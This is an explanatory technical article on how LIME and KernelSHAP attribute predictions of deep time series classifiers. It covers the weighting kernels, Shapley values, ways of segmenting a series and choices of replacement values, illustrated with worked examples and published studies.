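# LIME and KernelSHAP for deep time series classifiers, and the limits of model-agnostic attribution

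## How LIME and KernelSHAP work, and the networks they explain

LIME and KernelSHAP explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Both switch off parts of the input, record how the model's output changes, and give each part an *attribution*, a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. Both are *model-agnostic*, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs, not its weights, gradients or internal activity. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), with text and images as their main examples. Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). KernelSHAP follows LIME's basic procedure but weights the altered inputs differently, so that the attributions approximate Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing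 a payoff among players.

In a text the parts are words, and in an image they are patches of similar pixels. A time series has no such ready-made parts, which causes much of the difficulty in applying LIME and KernelSHAP to it.

### Time series classifiers

A time series is an ordered sequence of measurements, such as the voltage of a heartbeat or the acceleration of a wrist. Classifying it means assigning the whole series to one of a fixed set of classes. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) defines a univariate series as a single sequence and a multivariate series as several parallel sequences, called channels. Its archive contains 133 multivariate problems, more than three quarters of which come from motion data or from biosignals such as EEG. One problem is to distinguish physical activities using four ECG channels, each 2,500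 time points long, with only twelve training examples. Another is to classify the ethanol concentration of a liquid in a whisky bottle from its spectrum, which is a sequence ordered by wavelength rather than time. The usual benchmark for univariate work is the UCR archive, which has 128 datasets.

A deep classifier typically ends in a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw class scores into one positive number per class. Foumani, Miller and colleagues (2023) explain in *Deep Learning for Time Series Classification and Extrinsic Regression* that these numbers add up to 1 and serve as estimated class probabilities. LIME and KernelSHAP explain one of these probabilities at a time, usually the one for the predicted class. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, removing a stretch of signal can lower the predicted class's probability just by making the series look more like another class.

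Explanation studies most often examine convolutional networks, which slide short filters along the series and measure how strongly each position matches each filter. Wang, Yan and Oates (2016), in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the residual network, or ResNet, from image recognition. It has three blocks of three convolutional layers, with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output to make a deep network easier to train. A final layer averages each filter's response over the whole series. When *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018) compared nine deep models on 85 univariate datasets, ResNet performed best. InceptionTime (2019) is an ensemble of five convolutional networks that use filters of several lengths in parallel to detect both short spikes and long swells. It ends in the same averaging layer, which keeps a measure of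 how much of a pattern the series contains but largely discards where the pattern occurred.

Recurrent networks process the series one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest version as $h_t = \sigma(W^{In}x_t + W^{Rec}h_{t-1} + b)$. The state at time $t$ depends on the current value and the previous state, so a change to an early value can alter every later state. The LSTM and the GRU, the two widely used variants, add gates that control what the state retains. Foumani and colleagues found few recurrent classifiers, because such networks are slow to train on long series and can lose information about distant events. Recurrent networks are more often used for forecasting.

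Transformers relate every time step to every other through attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the series itself. Of the 54 new multivariate algorithms that Middlehurst and colleagues counted for 2025, 16 were transformers, 12 were foundation models, which are mostly pretrained on other data, and 7 were convolutional designs. ConvTran, a transformer that recurs in comparisons, combines attention with convolution.

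Deep networks compete with non-neural methods in time series classification. According to *Backpropagation-free Deep Learning for Time-Series Classification* (2026), HIVE-COTE 2.0, a non-neural ensemble, reaches 89% accuracy across 112 UCR datasets but takes more than 300 hours to train on the archive. *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (2026) describes InceptionTime as the first neural architecture to match the original HIVE-COTE, and it remains competitive. In *TimEE*, Küken, Hoo and colleagues (2026) ranked classifiers on all 128 UCR datasets by how well their scores separate the classes, and InceptionTime tied with their new pretrained transformer for the highest win rate. On 25 multivariate datasets, Middlehurst and colleagues found no significant difference between ConvTran and HIVE-COTE 2.0. The strength of non-neural classifiers is one practical argument for model-agnostic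 methods, because LIME and KernelSHAP apply to HIVE-COTE and InceptionTime in the same way, whereas explanations that need gradients cannot handle HIVE-COTE.

### The shared procedure

Both methods go through the same five steps.

1. Divide the series $x$ into $d$ *units*, each of which the procedure keeps or removes as a whole. A unit is often a *segment*, a run of consecutive time points.
2. Draw a collection of *masks*. A mask $z$ is a list of $d$ ones and zeros, with a one for each unit to keep and a zero for each unit to remove.
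3. Build one altered series $h_x(z)$ per mask. Most classifiers cannot accept gaps, so other values, the *replacement*, must go into every removed unit.
4. Query the model on each altered series and note its output for the class in question.
5. Fit a linear model to these outputs by weighted least squares:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i$$

The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the attribution of unit $i$. The fitted model $g$, called a surrogate, approximates the classifier on this one series and its altered versions. In *timeXplain*, Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020) write out the third step for segments. At each time $t$, the altered series keeps the original value $x_t$ if the mask keeps the segment containing $t$, and otherwise takes the value $r_t$ from a replacement series $r$.

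The weights in the last step can be applied in two ways, as a derivation in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows for KernelSHAP. One can draw masks by fair coin flips and multiply each squared error by its weight, or draw masks with probability proportional to the weight and count all errors equally. Both methods give the same fit in expectation.

The running example is a univariate series with two bumps, A and B, and a flat stretch, C, each treated as one unit. The classifier outputs 0.9 if at least one bump is present and 0.1 if neither is. A simple way to score the units is to remove one at a time and measure the change in output. Removing A or B alone leaves the output at 0.9 because the other bump is still present, and removing C has no effect. All three units therefore score 0, although the classification depends entirely on the bumps.

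Softmax saturation alone can make either bump enough for a confident prediction. If each bump adds a large amount to the class's raw score, one bump brings the softmax output close to its ceiling, and the second adds almost nothing. Series with repeated patterns, such as a run of heartbeats, offer many opportunities for this redundancy. It shows up only when a mask removes A and B together, which is why LIME and KernelSHAP query the model on combinations of removals.

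### LIME: weights for closeness

LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big[f(h_x(z)) - g(z)\big]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's output for one class, $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of a mask, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity. A complicated decision rule may be roughly linear near one input, so the fit should give more weight to altered inputs close to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues used $\pi_x = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance chosen to suit the type of data and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.

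*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form, in which $D$ is the Euclidean distance between the mask and the mask of all ones, so $D^2$ is the number of removed units. Each removed unit multiplies the weight by the same factor, $q = \exp(-1/\sigma^2)$, so a mask with two removals has weight $q^2$. A mask therefore counts as "close" when few units are missing, even if the signal has changed a lot. Removing a unit that contains a tall bump lowers the weight exactly as much as removing a flat one.

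Now apply this to the two bumps, using each of the eight possible masks once and no complexity penalty. Because the weights multiply across units, the fit behaves as if each unit were independently present with probability $1/(1+q)$. Bump A changes the output by 0.8 when B is absent and by nothing when B is present. B is absent with probability $q/(1+q)$, so LIME gives A an attribution of

$$\frac{0.8\,q}{1+q}$$

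and B the same, with 0 for C. At $q = 1$, where all masks count equally, that is 0.4 per bump. At $q = 0.1$ it is about 0.07. The series, the classifier, the units and the replacement have all stayed the same, and one setting of the explainer has changed the attributions more than fivefold. As $q$ approaches 0 the result approaches that of removing one unit at a time, which was 0 for everything. A strictly local explanation of this classifier is an empty one.

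Both bumps rank above the flat stretch at any $q$ above 0, but the sizes of their coefficients change with $q$. The fitted model also may not reproduce the prediction it is meant to explain. At $q = 1$ its intercept is 0.3, so it predicts 1.1 for the unaltered series, which is too high to be a probability. At $q = 0.1$ its prediction for the unaltered series is much closer, at 0.91, but it predicts 0.76 for the series with everything removed, where the classifier's output is 0.1.

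In the original algorithm, Ribeiro and colleagues keep explanations short by allowing at most $K$ non-zero coefficients. They select those units with the Lasso, a regression method that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refit. With $K = 1$, the explanation in the example would include only one of the two bumps, chosen by chance in the sampling. The algorithm also draws each mask by first choosing how many units to keep, with every number equally likely, and then choosing which ones. Masks that keep very few or very many units are therefore more common than if each unit were kept or dropped by a coin flip. Unless the fit corrects for it, this acts as a second set of weights on top of the first, so two implementations with the same $\sigma$ can still give different attributions.

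### Shapley values and the KernelSHAP weights

The Shapley value approaches the same problem by averaging over orders. Start with every unit removed, put the units back one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes as each one returns. A unit's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when the units in the set $S$ are present and the others removed. Then

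$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where the sum runs over all sets $S$ that do not contain $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Three units can be restored in six different orders. In three of these, A is restored before B and raises the output from 0.1 to 0.9. In the other three, B is already present and A adds nothing. A's average contribution is therefore 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.4 for B and 0 for C.

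These attributions add up to 0.8, the difference between the output for the full series and the output with everything removed. That holds for any model. Within a single order the changes always lead from the baseline $v(\emptyset)$, the output with every unit removed, up to the actual prediction $f(x)$, so their averages must do so too:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - v(\emptyset)$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy and define two others, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a unit that was absent to begin with gets no attribution. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a unit's contribution grows or stays the same whichever other units are present, the unit's attribution does not fall. Their main theorem is that, among explanations of the additive form $g$, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's weights are chosen heuristically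 and in general violate local accuracy, consistency or both. The 1.1 above is an example of violating local accuracy.

The theorem determines how to divide the difference once $v$ is fixed, but not which $v$ to use. The Shapley value splits the credit for a joint effect evenly between two interchangeable units. This is a reasonable way to assign credit, but it doesn't predict what removing a unit would do. Bump A has a Shapley value of 0.4, yet the output would not drop if only bump A were removed.

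Redundancy makes the order matter here. Without interaction between units, the calculation is simple. Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, derived the result for the autoregressive model, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of past ones. The Shapley value of a past value $y$ with coefficient $\beta$ is $\beta\,(y - y^{*})$, where $y^{*}$ is the replacement. Even in this simple case, the attribution depends on the replacement. A past value equal to its replacement gets an attribution of 0, however large its coefficient.

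Computing Shapley values directly takes $2^d$ masks, which for 20 units is already more than a million. KernelSHAP turns the calculation into the weighted regression of the five steps, which can work from a sample of masks. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns exactly the Shapley values if it uses all masks and no complexity penalty, and gives a mask with $k$ of its $d$ units present the weight

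$$\pi(k) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

At $k = 0$ and $k = d$ the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite. The fitted model must therefore match the baseline and the actual prediction exactly, and software imposes these two conditions directly.

The formula gives the same weight when $k$ and $d-k$ are swapped. With ten units, a mask that removes one of them has weight 0.1, and so does a mask that removes nine. A mask that removes five has weight 0.0014, one seventieth as much. The KernelSHAP weights are therefore high both for series that are nearly intact and for series that are nearly gone, so they do not measure closeness to the input. Lundberg and Lee plot this symmetric curve and note how much it differs from earlier choices. However, in setting up KernelSHAP for time series, Mujkanovic and colleagues describe a weight that shrinks as a mask moves away from all ones,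 which fits LIME's kernel but not KernelSHAP's.

The eight masks of the example show what is at stake.

| Units present | Output | LIME weight at $q = 0.1$ | KernelSHAP weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9 | 1 | infinite |
| A, B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| A, C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| B, C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1/3 |
| none | 0.1 | 0.001 | infinite |

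Only the last two rows provide evidence that the bumps matter. LIME at $q = 0.1$ gives them almost no weight, while KernelSHAP gives one as much weight as it gives any partial mask and fits the other exactly, which is why its attributions are 0.4, 0.4 and 0. A KernelSHAP explanation therefore also depends heavily on the classifier's output for series with almost everything removed, and few classifiers have been trained on such series.

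*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports more generally that the Shapley kernel and LIME's exponential kernel divide non-linear effects among the inputs in significantly different ways. LIME at $q = 1$ matched the Shapley values above only because there happened to be two bumps. With three interchangeable bumps, each has a Shapley value of 0.27, but LIME at $q = 1$ gives each 0.2.

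### What the methods leave open

Neither method specifies the units, and attributions depend on them even when the classifier is simple. Suppose someone cuts bump A into two halves, and the classifier recognises A only if both halves are present. The Shapley value of B rises from 0.4 to 0.53, while the two halves of A get 0.13 each, or 0.27 together, compared with 0.4 for the whole bump, even though the series and the classifier are unchanged. For some classes, no set of segments can explain the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues noted the equivalent problem in images, where the presence or absence of patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

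The choice of replacement is just as open. It determines every value of $v$ except the prediction being explained, including the baseline from which the attributions are measured. If the replacement itself contained a bump, A and B would have nothing to explain.

The two methods set their weights differently. LIME needs a value for $\sigma$, and the example shows how much can depend on that choice. KernelSHAP has no such setting because the theorem fixes the weights, but the user gives up the idea of a neighbourhood around the input.

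Three units need only eight queries, one for each possible mask, and the answer is exact. Finer units localise the evidence better, but each additional unit doubles the number of possible masks, so in practice both methods query only a sample of masks and their attributions carry sampling error. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining a prediction of Google's Inception image network took them around ten minutes.

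## Cutting a series into units that can be switched off

### Why single time points make poor units

The finest possible cut makes every time point its own unit. In GunPoint, a standard univariate dataset, each series tracks an actor's hand over 150 time points while the actor either draws a gun or points a finger. With one unit per time point, there are $2^{150}$ masks, or about $10^{45}$. Multivariate inputs are larger still. Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, explained a convolutional network whose input has 20 signals of 160 points each, or 3,200 values.

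Removing a single point also yields little information. In a smooth signal, the neighbours have almost the same value as the missing point, and a convolutional filter passing over the gap still matches most of the shape. This is the two-bump problem on a smaller scale, since each point is redundant while its neighbours remain. Solís-Martín and colleagues group adjacent points because LIME and SHAP rely on the output changing markedly when a relevant part of the input changes. Even a perfect regression would assign each point a tiny weight. If 20 points share a total of 0.4 evenly, each gets 0.02, which sampling error can easily exceed.

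Mujkanovic (2019) calls the one-unit-per-point scheme "direct mapping" in *Explaining the Predictions of Any Time Series Classifier*, the bachelor's thesis that preceded timeXplain. The scheme assumes nothing about how neighbouring points behave, but a regression with that many coefficients and only a few thousand samples fits noise.

### Equal slices and the coherence assumption

timeXplain, in which Mujkanovic and colleagues apply KernelSHAP to time series, cuts the series into slices whose lengths differ by at most one point. Switching a whole slice on or off is only sensible if the points within it influence the output in similar ways, which Mujkanovic and colleagues call the temporal coherence assumption. Over short distances it is plausible, since a classifier whose decision hung on isolated points would probably be overfitting. The further the assumption has to reach, the weaker it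 gets.

Coarse slices can therefore mislead. If a 50-point slice contains a five-point spike that raises the output by 0.3, and the other 45 points do nothing, the map marks all 50 points as important. If one half of a slice raises the output by 0.2 and the other half lowers it by 0.2, and the two effects add up, the slice gets 0, the same as a stretch that the classifier ignores. Mujkanovic gives the example of a toy series in which only the first and last rising slopes matter. The map made with narrow slices highlights both slopes, while the one made with wide slices looks quite different. Neither map shows whether the coherence assumption holds.

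timeXplain advises reading a slice's value as roughly the sum of the values its parts would get. When evidence is redundant, as with the two halves of bump A, that sum can differ from the slice's value.

Very fine slices again leave too few samples. timeXplain's experiments use 1,000 masks per run, which is fewer than seven per coefficient with 150 units and 33 with 30 units. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to masks that isolate a single unit, but there are too few of these as well. If 1,000 masks are drawn in proportion to those weights, only about 90 remove exactly one unit when there are 150, so roughly 60 or more units are never removed alone. With 30 units, about 130 masks remove exactly one, or more than four per unit.

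For a series of $T$ points, Mujkanovic and colleagues set the number of slices to

$$d = \min\left(\lfloor T/5 \rfloor,\ 30\right)$$

Each GunPoint series has 150 points, exactly where the two limits meet, so it is cut into 30 slices of five points each, with about a billion possible masks. Shorter series also get slices of roughly five points, but longer ones are capped at 30 slices, so their slices are wider. A stellar light curve of 4,767 points would have slices of about 159 points, which is a long span to treat as coherent.

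The rule came from preliminary experiments. As general guidance, Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest using the largest number of slices at which repeated runs still agree. This is a good check against noise, but it can't show whether the slices are narrow enough.

*Agnostic Local Explanation for Time Series Classification* (Guillemé, Masson and colleagues, 2019) had already adapted LIME in a similar way under the name LEFTIST. FZI's *LEFTIST*, the documentation of a public implementation, describes the units as "shapelets" with a preset length and position. The word usually means a short shape typical of a class, but here it means a fixed piece of the series. By default, the implementation uses ten equal segments and 1,000 altered series, with a straight line as the replacement. On GunPoint, each segment would be 15 points long, three times as long as in timeXplain. Ten segments allow only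 1,024 masks, so increasing the number of queries from 1,000 to 1,024 would be enough to try every mask once and remove the sampling error.

According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, a study by Guillemé and colleagues suggested that people could understand explanations built from preset pieces of a series. That does not show whether the pieces match anything the classifier responds to.

### Borders taken from the signal

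A fixed grid can split a pattern between two slices or combine it with unrelated signal. *TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) raised this objection to both LEFTIST and timeXplain and proposed several ways to set the slice borders based on the series itself.

Their symbolic cut uses SAX, which divides the range of values into horizontal bands and replaces each value with the letter of its band. Each run of the same letter becomes a segment, so the sequence aaabbaccc has four. The procedure starts with three bands and adds one at a time until the segment count is within about ten percent of what the user wants. Flat stretches then become long segments, while steep slopes cross several bands and break into short ones. A shallow feature can stay inside one band and end up in the same segment as its surroundings. That could matter on GunPoint, where Mujkanovic and colleagues found that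 a shapelet-based classifier mostly relied on the dip after the actor lowers the arm.

Other cuts in TS-MULE use the matrix profile. For every window of $m$ points, the profile records the distance to the most similar other window in the same series, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread, so values are low for recurring patterns and high for unusual ones. The "slopes" version puts borders at the $k$ places where the profile changes most steeply. The "bins" versions divide the profile's range into $k$ levels and group points at the same level. Where overlapping windows would put a point in two groups, one version assigns it to the lower level and the other to the higher.

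Schlegel and colleagues also tried windows that grow exponentially towards the end of the series, reasoning that this puts more weight on recent values. Longer windows also localise importance less precisely, and in classification there is usually no reason to favour the end.

They tested these cuts on forecasting models only. Their score compares the damage from altering high-attribution points with the damage from altering random ones, and a score above 1 is better than chance. Equal windows worked well on air-quality inputs of 24 time steps. On traffic inputs of 72 steps, the slopes version did better, scoring 3.4 for a convolutional network and 9.3 for an LSTM. The exponential windows scored below 1 on the traffic data for all three networks. These results are some evidence that adaptive borders help as series get longer, but 72 steps is less than half the length of a GunPoint series.

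*LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) adapts LIME to time series classification, using a method called NNSegment to cut the series into segments. NNSegment is based on the idea that every part of a series belongs either to a repeating pattern or to an anomaly. For each window of a fixed size, it finds the nearest neighbour, which is the other window that correlates with it most strongly. It marks a possible border where adjacent windows have different nearest neighbours. It then compares the ratio of mean to standard deviation on either side to decide which windows belong together, and stops at the number of segments the user has set.

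LIMESegment also changes how LIME measures the closeness of an altered series to the original. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the time axis to align two series before comparing them, instead of counting removed units. Removing a bump can then count for more than removing a flat stretch. Sivill and Flach report that the whole framework, which also includes its own replacement for switched-off units, outperformed earlier adaptations of LIME on various classification tasks.

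TS-MULE and NNSegment both place segment borders without using the classifier. *TSEXPLAIN* (2022), which segments aggregated series by what drives their changes, raises the same objection to NNSegment and other shape-based methods, and adds that they need the number of segments as an input. A visible change in the signal may be irrelevant to the classifier. Suppose the classifier reacts to the corner where a plateau turns into a slope. A change-point method will tend to put a border on that corner. Removing the segment on either side destroys the corner, so the attribution spreads over two whole segments, although the evidence is a few points around their common border.

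### Segments around learned shapes

*SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses class labels to find the units. It first trains a small separate model to learn a set of shapelets, here in the usual sense of short shapes that help to tell classes apart. The training objective rewards shapelets for predicting the class and for closely matching some stretch of the series, and penalises them for resembling each other.

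To explain a new series, ShapeX slides each shapelet along it and computes an activation at every time point, which measures how well that shapelet fits there compared with the others. The points where a shapelet's activation exceeds a threshold form its segment. ShapeX then computes Shapley values for these segments, replacing each switched-off segment with a straight line. To save queries, it considers only combinations of segments connected to the one being scored, so the result approximates the full Shapley average.

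The main test used a transformer and heartbeat recordings in which labels mark the QRS complex, the sharp spike of each beat that matters for diagnosing arrhythmia. ShapeX scored 0.72 and the best competing method 0.66, where 1 means that the attributions pick out the labelled points perfectly. When Huang and colleagues substituted shapelets from an existing shapelet classifier, the score fell to 0.47, so performance depends heavily on how the shapes are learned. The labels mark where a cardiologist would look, so a faithful explanation would score badly if the network classified heartbeats by some other feature.

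Huang and colleagues also replaced their segments with equal slices of various lengths on two real datasets, and performance dropped. Two datasets are weak evidence for a general advantage. Their much larger comparison, on 112 UCR datasets, compared ShapeX with methods such as integrated gradients and learned masks, but did not include KernelSHAP with equal slices.

A more basic weakness of ShapeX as a way to explain a particular model is that its shapelets come from the data and the class labels. They describe what distinguishes the classes, but the classifier may have learned something else. If it relies on a recording artefact that no shapelet covers, ShapeX may have no unit to which it can attribute the artefact's influence. Users also have to choose the number and length of the shapelets and the activation threshold, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these may need tuning for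 each dataset.

### Eight segmentations compared

*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compares equal slices with seven alternatives, which is the most direct test of whether the borders matter.

| Segmentation | How it places borders |
|---|---|
| Equal length | Cuts slices whose lengths differ by at most one point |
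| ClaSP | Trains a classifier at each possible border to tell the left side from the right, and keeps the peaks in its score |
| Information gain | Adds one border at a time, choosing the one that reduces entropy most |
| Greedy Gaussian | Models each segment as Gaussian and looks for the borders with the highest likelihood |
| NNSegment | Cuts where adjacent windows have different nearest neighbours |
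| Binary | Splits at the strongest change, then repeats within each part |
| Bottom-up | Starts with many short, equal pieces and merges adjacent ones |
| Kernel change-point detection | Looks for shifts in the mean after transforming the signal with a kernel |

The five datasets were GunPoint, three-channel accelerometer recordings of gestures, two-channel recordings of eye movements, eight channels of body positions during a weightlifting exercise, and the Kepler light curves, which have 4,767 brightness measurements per star and seven classes of star. ResNet was the only deep network among the four classifiers. The others were MiniRocket, which feeds the responses of many convolutional filters to a linear model, the quantile-based QUANT, and a random forest. Papadeas and colleagues computed attributions with Shapley value sampling, which estimates the same quantity as KernelSHAP without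 the regression. They replaced switched-off units with either zeros or the average of the training series. They scored the attributions with InterpretTime and AUC Difference, which both alter points in order of attribution and track the classifier's output.

For most pairs of dataset and classifier, changing the segmentation or the replacement hardly affected the scores. Papadeas and colleagues recommend equal slices as the default because they matched or beat most of the alternatives and need almost no computation. NNSegment, the segmentation method in LIMESegment, showed no general advantage, so LIMESegment's reported gains may come more from its replacement or its distance measure than from where it cuts.

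The scores were similar partly because the segmentations were similar. Outside the Kepler data, most of the alternatives produced segments of fairly even length. The study is therefore weaker evidence about very different segmentations, and it did not include learned shapelets like those of ShapeX.

The one exception that Papadeas and colleagues examine for a deep network is ResNet on the Kepler data, where the binary, information gain and greedy Gaussian methods produced a mixture of very long and very short segments. These methods scored worse than the rest when the replacement was zero and the scoring procedure inserted random noise, but better when the scoring procedure inserted the global mean, especially with the average series as the replacement. Under AUC Difference, most segmentations performed about the same. Because the ranking of segmentations reverses with the scoring procedure,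 it is not much help in choosing one.

The other exceptions occurred with MiniRocket and mainly concerned which replacement scored best. Under AUC Difference, it was the average series on both GunPoint and the weightlifting data. Under InterpretTime, it was zeros on GunPoint, but on the weightlifting data it depended on the values InterpretTime inserted.

Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the segmentation method. This is probably right, and it fits the argument about coarse and fine slices. However, their reported comparisons don't establish it, because they vary the segmentation method, the replacement and the scoring, but not the number of segments.

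Skandali (2026), in *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification*, avoids fixing the number in advance. Her method starts with a change-point algorithm that penalises extra borders, splits segments that are still too long, and can then look inside the highest-scoring segments for the parts that matter most. She also treats each segment as one of only two players, the other being the entire rest of the series. With $N$ for the set of all segments, the Shapley value then reduces to

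$$\phi_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\big]$$

This takes two queries per segment plus two shared ones, or 62 for 30 segments, and involves no sampling. In the two-bump example it still gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0. With three interchangeable bumps, each also gets 0.4, so the attributions add up to 1.2 when there is only 0.8 to divide. The method therefore saves queries but does not guarantee local accuracy.

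*TimeSeg*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, still describes existing methods as often lacking a principled definition of a meaningful segment.

### Dividing a segment's value by its length

Most scoring procedures need a value for each time point, which is a problem when segments differ in length. Giving every point the value of its segment multiplies the segment's total by its number of points. The points in a 50-point segment with a value of 0.3 would add up to 15, although a probability cannot change by more than 1, while those in a five-point segment with a value of 0.1 would add up to 0.5.

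Papadeas and colleagues divide the segment's value by its length instead:

$$\phi_t = \frac{\phi_S}{|S|}$$

where $\phi_S$ is the value of segment $S$, $|S|$ is the number of points in it, and $t$ is any one of them. The long segment now gives $0.3/50 = 0.006$ per point and the short one $0.1/5 = 0.02$. The points add up to the right totals again, and the ranking has flipped. Points in the short segment now come first.

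The correction improved scores in the large majority of cases. The gains were largest on the eye-movement and Kepler data, where segment lengths were most uneven. Equal slices were practically unaffected because every value is divided by nearly the same number. Mujkanovic and colleagues used the same division in 2020 to compare timeXplain with methods that score individual points, although Papadeas and colleagues present the technique as new.

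Part of the improvement comes from the scoring method. When a test alters a fixed share of the points at each step, a ranking scores higher if it puts the most evidence per point first, as the division does. The undivided values are still the ones to use for finding which segment contributed most, and there the long segment leads by 0.3 to 0.1.

The division also relies on the coherence assumption. If only five of the 50 points accounted for the whole 0.3, each should get 0.06 and rank above every point in the short segment. The division instead gives each of them 0.006, which ranks them below every point in that segment.

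## What replaces the part of the signal that is removed

LIME and KernelSHAP simulate the absence of a segment by replacing its values, because a network needs a value at every time point and cutting the segment out would shift everything after it. The segment borders determine which points are masked together, but the replacement values must be chosen separately.

### The available replacements

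Many replacements come from a background set, a collection of example series such as the training or test data. Mujkanovic and colleagues define five of this kind in timeXplain. Their local mean averages the background series separately at each time $t$:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} s_t$$

Here $S$ is the background set and $s_t$ is the value of series $s$ at time $t$. The global mean also averages over time, so it is a single constant. Two noise versions draw values from a Gaussian distribution, one using the mean and variance at each time point and the other using those of the whole set. The fifth option copies the corresponding stretch from a randomly chosen background series.

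| Replacement | What goes into the segment | What remains or appears |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 at every point | A flat line, often with a jump at each end |
| Global mean | One constant for all times and series | The same, at a typical level |
| Local mean | The average series at those times | Any shape that most series share |
| Global noise | Random values with the overall mean and spread | Rapid fluctuations |
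| Local noise | Random values with the mean and spread at each time | The shared shape plus fluctuations |
| Real stretch | The same stretch of another series | Evidence for that series' class, and possible jumps |
| Interpolation | A straight line between the segment's ends | The level and slow trend |
| Blur | A moving average of the series itself | Slow changes |
| Learned generator | Values predicted from other parts of the series | Whatever those parts imply |

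If the data are standardised to mean zero, replacing the removed part with zeros is the same as replacing it with the global mean. On raw data the two can differ greatly, because zero may lie far outside the range of a temperature or a blood pressure.

Blurring comes from Dynamask, introduced in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021). It learns a mask with values between 0 and 1 and uses it to fade each point towards an average of its neighbours. One version averages over a window on both sides of the point, and another uses only past values. A moving average over 41 points almost erases a five-point spike but leaves a bump 200 points wide nearly intact. If the classifier relied on the bump, blurring would barely change the output, so the bump's attribution would be close to 0. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) learns the replacement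 as well as the mask.

With real series there is a further choice between averaging the series and averaging the outputs. Suppose half the background series have an upward bump at A and half a downward one, and the classifier outputs 0.9 for either. The average series is flat at A, so the classifier outputs 0.1 for it. Inserting each background series in turn and averaging the outputs gives 0.9. The standard KernelSHAP estimate uses the second approach, as Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write it out:

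$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_S,\, x^{k}_{\bar S})$$

From here on, $S$ is the set of units present, as in the Shapley formula, and $\bar S$ is the set of removed units. The values $x^k$ come from the $k$-th of $K$ background series, so each mask needs $K$ queries instead of one. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025), the comparison method for electricity forecasts makes 26,000 model calls per explanation, even with only 13 units. It replaces each removed day with 24 consecutive values from the training data. These values form a smooth daily curve, but the curve may not fit the surrounding days or the other inputs.

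### Why no replacement is free of information

Ideally, a replacement would carry no information, so any change in the output would come from losing the original segment. Mujkanovic and colleagues call this the void-information assumption and acknowledge that no replacement fully meets it. The classifier may treat the inserted values as evidence for some class. On an ECG, for example, a flat line can mean a stopped heart or a loose electrode.

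A softmax classifier makes a prediction even for a series of zeros, because its outputs always add up to 1. It either gives some class a higher probability or spreads the probability evenly, which is still a prediction. Its output for the fully replaced series becomes the baseline for all the attributions.

If the replacement is a flat line, the attributions cannot show that a classifier relies on flatness. In the two-bump example, the classifier assigns a completely flat series to the class "no bump" with probability 0.9. Masking with a flat line leaves this series unchanged, so all attributions are 0, although the prediction rests entirely on the absence of bumps. If the replacements come from a series with both bumps, the baseline for "no bump" falls to 0.1. Units A and B then get 0.4 each, because both must be flat for the output to rise to 0.9.

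Replacements also create *off-manifold inputs*, altered series unlike any that the real process would produce. The term pictures realistic inputs as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible inputs. Replacing a segment at level 2 with zeros creates a jump of 2 at each end. A convolutional filter that measures the difference between neighbouring values will respond strongly to both jumps, and the regression attributes the effect to the segment. Replacements taken from real series have realistic interiors but can produce similar jumps where they join the original series.

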